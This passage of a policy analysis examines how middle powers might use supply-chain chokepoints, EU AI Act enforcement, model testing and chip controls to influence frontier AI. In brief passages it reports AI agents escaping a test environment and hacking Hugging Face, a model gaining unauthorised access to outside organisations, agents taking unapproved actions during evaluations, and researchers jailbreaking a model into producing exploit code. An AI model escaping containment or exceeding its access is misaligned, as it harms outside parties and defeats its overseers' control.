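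South Korea could probably do the most damage in the short run by withholding high-bandwidth memory, which accelerators need to work. *Visions of Sovereign AI* (Brause and Mulani) describes the supply as a South Korean duopoly, which is a slight overstatement because the American company Micron also makes it. Micron could not replace SK Hynix and Samsung within months, but Washington would have a domestic producer to finance, which it lacks for EUV machines. The two South Korean companies also rely on American chipmaking tools and spare parts, and American troops help defend the country against North Korea. If Seoul cut off the supply, it would put all of that at risk and lose sales of a product in great demand.

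### China's rare earths

China has used its chokepoint on rare earths against the United States and got something in return. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90 percent of it.

On 4 April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Triolo sees this as a response to American technology controls, but President Trump had also announced tariffs on most of the world two days earlier. After talks in Geneva and London, the two governments agreed in June that China would resume exports and the United States would end some of its export curbs (Ticong, 2025, *Trump Declares Rare Earth Deal With China a 'GREAT' Win*).

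The second round gives clearer evidence of an exchange. In late September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. On 9 October, China added five more rare earths to its controls and claimed authority over foreign products made with Chinese rare earths. Farrell wrote that month that this claim deliberately copied the American foreign direct product rule. Under the new rules, China would have refused supplies to foreign arms makers.

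Within about three weeks, the United States and China had a deal. In an interview quoted by Kharon, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Washington was suspending the Affiliates Rule for a year "in return for" the suspension of China's rare-earth measures. China's commerce ministry announced the same exchange, according to Pillsbury, an American law firm. Both governments had a motive to present the deal as balanced, but they agreed on what they had traded. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) also lists a tariff cut of ten percentage points, but links it to the fentanyl trade.

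| | Netherlands, 2022 to 2024 | China, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Input hard to replace | Yes, especially EUV machines | Yes, for several years |
| Leading power loses more | No, ASML would lose its American parts and much of its business | Probably, since rare earths earn China little and many American factories need them |
| Can endure retaliation | No, it relies on American components and defence | Yes, at least for a while; it was already under American controls and had no alliance to lose |
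| Government can direct companies | Partly | Yes, through a national licensing system |

China therefore met the two conditions that the Netherlands did not, relative cost and endurance. It also had an advantage that Dylan's list does not include. Farrell stresses that China had spent years building the bureaucracy to run such a system, and that it demanded detailed company information from licence applicants. This gave China what Farrell and Newman call a panopticon, as well as a chokepoint.

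China won only a limited concession from Washington, which suspended a rule that was about six weeks old but kept its main controls on accelerators and chipmaking tools. On 9 November 2026 both governments extended their suspensions by two months, to 10 January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2026; AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). A week later, just before President Trump was due to meet President Xi, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese companies renting chips abroad. Rare earths apparently gave China enough leverage to get one new control suspended but not to prevent others.

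The United States did not get everything it wanted either. The White House described the 2025 deal as the "de facto removal" of controls that China had imposed since 2023. But Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that China still requires licenses for the first seven elements. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), American officials were still seeking relief from shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium in May 2026.

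For a middle power, withholding a cheap material that expensive industries cannot do without is a better threat than withholding an expensive machine whose sales support its own economy. By that test, Japan's photoresist is more like rare earths than ASML's machines are. China's endurance is much harder for a middle power to copy, because it came from China's size and its independence from American protection.

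The same deal also showed that a dispute over a smaller state's useful company can become part of a bargain between the two great powers. The Dutch government had taken control of the chipmaker Nexperia, and the White House listed China's promise to let exports resume from Nexperia's Chinese plants among the concessions Washington had obtained.

### Europe, Japan and South Korea together

No single middle power meets all the conditions, but several might meet them jointly. Brookings lists what Europe, Japan and South Korea supply to the American technology industry: lithography machines, optics, measuring tools, materials, wafers, memory and production equipment. Washington could try to replace one of these by funding an American company, but replacing all of them would take many years, and a joint stoppage would delay data-centre projects worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Marks, in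 *Chokepoints Cut Both Ways*, sees this mutual dependence as a reason to think that middle powers have more influence than they seem to.

The group would still struggle to endure retaliation. Its members rely on the United States for accelerators, cloud services, and much of their defence. Brookings expects that even a coalition that threatened nobody might face licence conditions on accelerators, tariffs on chips, or pressure through security relationships. Brookings therefore argues against using these supplies to apply pressure. It would rather make the mutual dependence more visible, so that both sides have a reason for restraint.

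Members would also be tempted to leave the costs to one another. Suppose an American rule costs the EU, Japan and South Korea 3 billion euros a year each, and withholding supplies until Washington drops the rule would cost each of them 2 billion. If any two could force Washington to give way, each would prefer to let the other two do it, because it would gain 3 billion by sitting out but only 1 billion by taking part. All three might then sit out, and the rule would stay in place.

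If success required all three members to hold out, sitting out would no longer benefit anyone, but Washington could break up the group by exempting one of them. Japan would gain 3 billion from an exemption and only 1 billion from holding out with the others. Washington has a precedent for such an exemption, since BIS's tool rules of December 2024 exempted Japan and the Netherlands by name but not South Korea.

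These governments also have reasons to distrust one another. Japan restricted chemical exports to South Korea in 2019, and the two countries' chip companies compete. The European Union would need a common position among 27 governments with separate licensing authorities. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom, finds that the Cold War allies had damaging quarrels even though their conditions for cooperation were better than those of today's allies. The United States led CoCom, and a coalition formed against American wishes would probably have a harder time.

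Coalitions have done better at refusing American demands than at withholding supplies. In the 1982 pipeline dispute, European governments told their companies to keep selling, which the companies already wanted to do, and Washington gave way within five months. Joining a refusal lets a government keep trade that it would give up by joining a supply cutoff. The Netherlands can therefore reasonably hope for more help against the MATCH Act than for a plan to withhold lithography machines.

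### How leverage wears off

Any threat to withhold supplies has a limited life. Pressure begins when the customer's stock runs out and ends when a substitute is ready:

period of pressure = time to bring in a substitute − time the stock lasts

If a factory has three months of a chemical in stock and needs 18 months to test and approve another supplier's product, a cutoff leaves it without the chemical for 15 months. If it builds up a year's stock after the first warning, the gap shrinks to six months. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* argues more generally that market share alone is a poor measure of leverage, because switching costs, stocks and construction times matter too.

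Using leverage also gives the other side a reason to look for substitutes. The blogger guywj compares leverage to a bee's sting, which the bee can use only once. The United States is now spending heavily on mines and refineries, although Triolo thinks replacing Chinese supplies will take many years and eventually hundreds of billions of dollars. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a mathematical model of export controls in which very strict rules speed up the target's own innovation, while very loose rules let the target keep evading them.

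In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had built a prototype EUV machine. ORF Middle East, which cites the report, says the machine was not yet commercially viable. Turning a prototype into a useful product takes a long time in this industry. ASML delivered its first EUV demonstration machines in 2006, and chipmakers began volume production with the technology only in 2019. Chinese engineers may need less time, since they know the method works and can study what ASML did. It is also hard to say how much of their progress the export controls caused, because China wanted its own chip industry long before 2019.

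A working Chinese lithography machine would make Dutch cooperation less valuable to the United States. Washington courts and threatens the Dutch government because ASML's sales determine how advanced China's chip factories can become, and it would have less reason to do either if those factories had a domestic supplier. The Dutch would still have as much to withhold from the United States as before, because American chipmakers would be very unlikely to buy the Chinese machine.

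ORF Middle East proposes that Japan, South Korea, the UAE and India build a rival to ASML's scanner. Japan would supply materials, South Korea factories for testing, the UAE money and India engineers. The project would take many years and might well fail. If it succeeded, this group of middle powers would remove a chokepoint held by another middle power, the Netherlands, and American chipmakers would gain a second supplier.

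ASML's position could grow stronger over the next few years. Dylan estimates that it makes about 70 EUV machines a year and expects this output to limit the expansion of AI as demand for chips grows. ASML could then charge considerably more for each machine, which would increase Dutch tax revenue. That revenue is a more dependable benefit of controlling a chokepoint than influence over American policy.

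## What influence remains over the safety of frontier AI

A government without a frontier developer cannot order a laboratory to stop a training run, but it can regulate what AI companies sell in its market, test their models, or set conditions on the data centres it hosts or on the supply of chips and chipmaking tools. The United States has a more direct method, which it used on one of its own companies in June 2026.

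### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for cyber defence. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

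Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to list software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reported that a senior White House official told Politico the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours" to cooperate. Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the problem, replied that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If Anthropic was right, the order denied foreigners something they could already get from a Chinese company.

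The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a single company in confidence that it needs a licence immediately. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule on military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but applied to all foreign nationals. It also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology.

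American law probably does not cover remote use of a model. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer, not a copy of the model, and BIS had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The Commerce Department could argue that users can extract the technology through distillation, which means asking a model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review considers this argument a stretch. The same regulations let companies in the United States give foreigners compiled software, even though an engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it.

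Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the order's legal basis plausible on its face. But he notes that in January the House of Representatives felt it necessary to pass a bill extending export controls to remote access. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, although it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the US government early access to its most capable models, staff to help officials test them, and computing power for government research.

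Allied politicians mostly complained about losing access. British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. At the G7 summit on 17 June, President Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of such models, but called their response "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). The leaders also discussed giving allies access through "trusted partners" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models*).

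Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Washington can withdraw a model within days, without published criteria and usually without any remedy for customers. They also cite reports that other leading developers have given the government a say over who may use their most advanced systems.

The order also shows that the US government decides whether a model is safe enough. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). British users still lost access, and Anthropic's account of the repair does not mention any allied government.

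### Regulating the European market

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, including those from American and Chinese developers. Developers comply because they want European customers. If it is cheaper to build one model for every market, European rules can also change what users elsewhere get, an influence scholars call the Brussels effect.

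According to Tech Policy Press, providers must document their models, give necessary information to companies that build on them, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, test them with deliberate attacks, report serious incidents and protect them against cyberattacks. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how to meet these duties.

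The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

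So far the Commission has mostly requested information. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the requests as the first test of the rules.

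Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). One likely reason is that the OpenAI agent was still being tested inside the company, while the Act mainly regulates models on the European market. If the Commission loses this argument, its rules will not cover some of the most dangerous stages of a model's development. The EU is also still revising the Act through a simplification package, as the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) notes.

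The main objection to this route is that companies can satisfy Europe without changing their models. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) describes a developer deciding whether to prepare its safety paperwork for Europe alone or in a form that other regulators could accept. Schwab and colleagues summarise Christoph's related argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give only European customers the full documentation. Under the EU's data protection law, by contrast, companies had to rebuild their data-handling systems, and then had little reason to keep a weaker version for other markets.

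Schwab and colleagues also cite the opposite view, that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so a company that signs the Code will follow it worldwide. This argument is more convincing for testing and security, since a developer can hardly protect a model's weights from theft only in Europe. But the Code may require little that companies were not already doing. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, an Oxford study, found precedents in the documents of at least five companies for most of the safety measures it examined. A binding rule would still be useful if a company later wanted to drop one of these measures.

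A recall would be hard to use because, like the June order, it would take a model away from European customers. Politicians who had just protested against losing Fable 5 would have to defend doing the same thing themselves. Companies have more reason to expect a fine, because it lets customers keep the model.

### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

Few other middle powers have authority comparable to the EU's. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, as of July 2026. They looked for provisions on assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 percent of all the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU required developers to evaluate their models.

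The rules also mostly apply only after misuse, because prohibitions covered what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. About four-fifths of the responsible bodies had mandates older than general-purpose AI, so they regulate companies they already knew, such as banks and online platforms, more readily than an AI laboratory in San Francisco.

Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can close many of these gaps without waiting for an international agreement. A country could, for example, require companies that sell a model there to report serious incidents. The main limit on this power is the size of the country's market. A developer would probably comply for Japan, but it might withdraw from a small country that asked for much more than its neighbours.

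### Testing models

Britain has no general law on frontier models, but it has the AI Security Institute, a government body it founded in 2023. Its researchers try to get dangerous help from a model, break its safeguards, or measure how far it can get in an attack on a computer network. Developers can then fix problems before release, and governments learn what attackers may soon be able to do.

The institute's assessment of Kimi K3 with its American counterpart shows how quickly this can happen. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. The two institutes published their findings on 23 July. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on a test of exploiting recent browser flaws, compared with 24 percent for the previous best open-weight model. The testers also found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

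The score comes from a single benchmark, so it is imprecise. The result was still useful to British officials, because anyone can run a model without safeguards once its weights are public. The institutes had no authority to delay the release.

Testing carries its own risks. According to Schwab and colleagues, the British institute reported in July 19 events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unapproved action against real systems or people. The institute deserves credit for disclosing this, and other testers can learn from it, but every new testing body would need to contain its experiments.

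The main weakness is that the testers depend on the companies. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in their sample could act on what they discovered. Developers of closed models have to grant testers access, and could withdraw it if the results became embarrassing. Since June 2026, Washington has also been able to block access. The June order at first contained no exception for allied governments, so by its terms it also covered British testers.

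A country could reduce this dependence by having its testers work with a regulator that can demand access. The EU's AI Office has that power, while Britain has the longer record of testing. If the Commission relied on British results when deciding whether to restrict a model, developers would have more reason to cooperate with both.

### Conditions on data centres

A host country can decide who builds on its land and connects to its grid. It could make a permit depend on good security against theft of model weights, outside testing of models trained at the site, or the right to shut the site down in an emergency.

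A host country can detect computing on the scale of a large training run from its electricity use, without seeing the model. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, 50,000 H100s draw roughly 70 megawatts, and a steady load of that size for two months is hard to hide from an electricity company. Power use alone does not show whether the computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so an inspector would also need records from the operator.

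The conditions on Gulf data centres so far come mainly from Washington. The UAE's G42 installed monitoring to American specifications and did not publicly ask American laboratories for safety commitments in return. The UAE wants the chips more than the companies need the site, so it has little leverage to add demands.

A developer that dislikes a host country's condition can usually train elsewhere. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Nolan cites. Host countries also compete, so a developer could choose Thailand if Malaysia required outside testing.

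Host countries may gain influence if companies run short of places to build. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a survey in which American opposition to local data centres rose by 12 percentage points in four months. If sites do become scarce, several hosts could agree on the same minimum conditions. Protection against theft would be the easiest condition to start with, because Washington already wants it.

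### Location checks and conditions on supply

Controls on chips could also help governments monitor AI development. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted.

One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

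1. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the answer took.

No signal travels faster than light, and in optical fibre it covers about 200,000 kilometres a second. The time therefore sets a limit on the distance:

greatest distance = response time × signal speed ÷ 2

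If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away by fibre. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip cannot be there. A slow response is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because networks are often congested. Someone could also defeat this location check by extracting the chip's key and using it in another device in Singapore.

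Middle powers could run the servers themselves. Singapore, for example, could use its own records to answer an American accusation that it tolerates smuggling. If all the reports went to BIS, host countries would give Washington a register of their computing equipment and get little influence in return.

A location check also does not show who is using a chip over the internet, which is why BIS needed its November 2026 rule on renting. It cannot show whether anyone is training a dangerous model either. Researchers have proposed chips that record how much computing a training run uses. These would help governments verify a future agreement on very large runs, but every major chip supplier would have to take part.

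A more ambitious idea is to supply chips or tools only to developers that make safety commitments. Suppose the Netherlands wanted every laboratory that uses chips printed on new ASML machines to accept outside testing. ASML sells to TSMC, which makes chips for Nvidia, which sells them to cloud companies, which rent them to the laboratory. The condition would have to bind every company in this chain, and Dutch law has nothing like the American foreign direct product rule to enforce it. Laboratories could also keep using the chips they already have, so the pressure would build slowly.

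Washington would see such a condition as an attempt to regulate American companies. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would be as exposed to American retaliation over a safety demand as over any other use of their chokepoints.

Governments could instead offer something in exchange. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that people will find ways around any single control, including chip controls, and proposes several layers of rules, for example on the computing power used in training. Elsewhere, Chatham House advises middle powers to trade specialised skills for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing power. Forethought, a research organisation, wants middle powers to insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and to use their leverage to ensure that a future superintelligent system refuses to help the United States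 or China disempower them.

A government negotiating for guaranteed access to a model could also ask for early testing and copies of incident reports, since access alone would not make the model safer. Both would take a developer little effort and would help the government judge whether the developer had kept any larger promise about how its models behave.

### Whether export controls make AI safer

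Washington's main stated aim is to slow China, but some people also see chip controls as a safety measure. The arguments on both sides depend on several premises:

| Argument | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Controls slow less cautious rivals | Chinese developers take fewer precautions, the controls really delay them, and American developers use the extra time for safety |
| Controls keep frontier computing where governments can supervise it | The United States supervises its own developers well |
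| Controls speed up substitution | China would have moved more slowly without them, and its substitutes arrive soon enough to matter |
| Controls concentrate decisions in one government | That government sometimes acts badly, and nobody else can correct it |
| Controls weaken allied voices | Allies would otherwise press for safety, and Washington would listen |

The Kimi K3 assessment gives some support to the claim that Chinese developers are less cautious, though it covers only one company and one type of danger. Chip shortages probably explain part of the model's lag behind the leading American models. China Books Review's *Before parity* predicts that Washington will tighten its chip controls again to delay China's equivalent of Mythos.

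It is less clear that American companies use the delay for safety, and the controls do not require them to. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the Hugging Face incident happened because OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards and failed to isolate the test properly. American developers also compete with one another, so slowing China does not remove the pressure to release models quickly.

The United States can intervene when computing is on its territory, as it did in June. An executive order of 2 June had also begun a process for reviewing frontier models before release. But Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government still has no trusted, standard way to assess such models or respond proportionately. Supervision without good procedures is better than none, but it gives allies little assurance.

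The substitution argument depends on what Washington controls. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, and the controls had largely collapsed by 2000 because people could copy the software almost for free. Woodward and Rogoyski see the same problem with open-weight models. The problem is smaller for lithography machines, which are much harder to copy. Graylin and Rosenwasser think export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading and the United States should put more effort into regulating AI at home.

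Substitution also affects safety directly. The think tank CEPA argues that the June order led European and Asian customers to look for other suppliers, including Chinese developers of open-weight models. If Anthropic's tests were accurate, the order gave little protection and encouraged some users to switch to models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

Leaving these decisions to one government also carries risks. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that officials can use safety measures as political leverage over companies. Rozenshtein notes that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic before the June order, that the defence secretary celebrated the order, and that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. This does not prove a political motive, since Amazon's finding was real. But foreign governments had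 no way to check the reasons for the order or to appeal it.

The evidence on whether allies still influence frontier AI safety is mixed. In Evian, Macron used his influence with Trump to ask for access, which left him less influence to use on safety. Yet the shock also put AI governance on the leaders' agenda, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, said the leaders broadly agreed that "we need something". According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the European Commission is considering pushing for a global AI agreement after the American midterm elections. It is uncertain whether Washington would have listened to its allies even without the controls.

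The safety case is stronger for controls on chips and tools than for sudden restrictions on models. Chip controls delay rivals that cannot easily find a substitute. The June order targeted an ability that other models apparently already had, and allies bore much of the burden.

### Leicht's criticism and the replies

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, questions whether middle powers should try to influence frontier development at all. His January 2026 essay, *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, is addressed to people who work on AI safety. He argues that they have tried to use middle powers to change what happens in American and Chinese laboratories, and that this does not work.

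His main evidence is the EU's AI Act. He thinks the safety chapter of the Code of Practice is well designed, but expects developers to enlist the American government against any rule they find too burdensome. He also doubts that the Act's transparency rules add much to SB 53, California's law on frontier models. He concludes that "the heyday of governing the US from outside its borders is over," because regulation from abroad worked best when mid-level officials could settle it with little public attention, and AI is now too politically important for that.

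Leicht also thinks that trying to regulate American laboratories does harm, because American opponents of safety rules can dismiss them as a European import, and because a government that uses its limited influence this way has less left for its own interests. He criticises a proposal by the safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI under which middle powers would threaten critical digital infrastructure to force a change in American policy. He accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have "real leverage", but says using it would be "economically suicidal".

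Leicht would rather have safety experts help middle powers defend themselves against AI-assisted crime and terrorism, keep their economies from losing too much income to American developers, and avoid conflicts that could destabilise the world. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) adds that middle powers can compete in using frontier AI well. Leicht thinks that if these countries became strong enough, they might one day influence its development again.

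Schwab and colleagues reply that nobody could properly judge this criticism without knowing which rules middle powers had adopted. Their results partly support Leicht, because few of the rules bind developers. But Schwab and colleagues also argue that middle powers can build the practical systems that an international agreement would need, such as incident reporting and evaluation. Building these systems is less ambitious than what Leicht criticizes and doesn't require confronting Washington.

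Events since January have not settled the argument about Europe. The Commission gained its enforcement powers in August and has started to use them, which counts against the idea that the rules would go unenforced. But it has not yet met the test Leicht proposed, which is to make a leading American developer do something costly against Washington's wishes.

Leicht later examined what it would take to build a frontier laboratory outside the United States. Reed (2026), who interviewed him that June, reports that he put the cost of a joint allied project at $500 billion and thought it would probably not happen. That amount is less than two years of American private investment in AI at its 2025 level, which Brookings puts at nearly $286 billion. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, praises the essay but worries that readers will take it as a reason to do nothing. Smaller measures such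 as testing and incident reporting are easier to defend, because they are useful even if no allied laboratory is built.

Leicht's own strategy also depends on Washington, because a country cannot use frontier AI well, or defend itself with it, if it loses access to the best models. In May 2026, a month before the June order, Leicht warned in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, that access would soon be "scarce and selective". Governments that follow his advice will therefore have to negotiate access with the United States and its developers, and they could ask for safety information in the same talks.

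Work on frontier development cannot always be separated from work on national defence. The assessment of Kimi K3 examined how well the developer had restrained its model, and also gave British officials an early estimate of the attacks their hospitals and banks might face.
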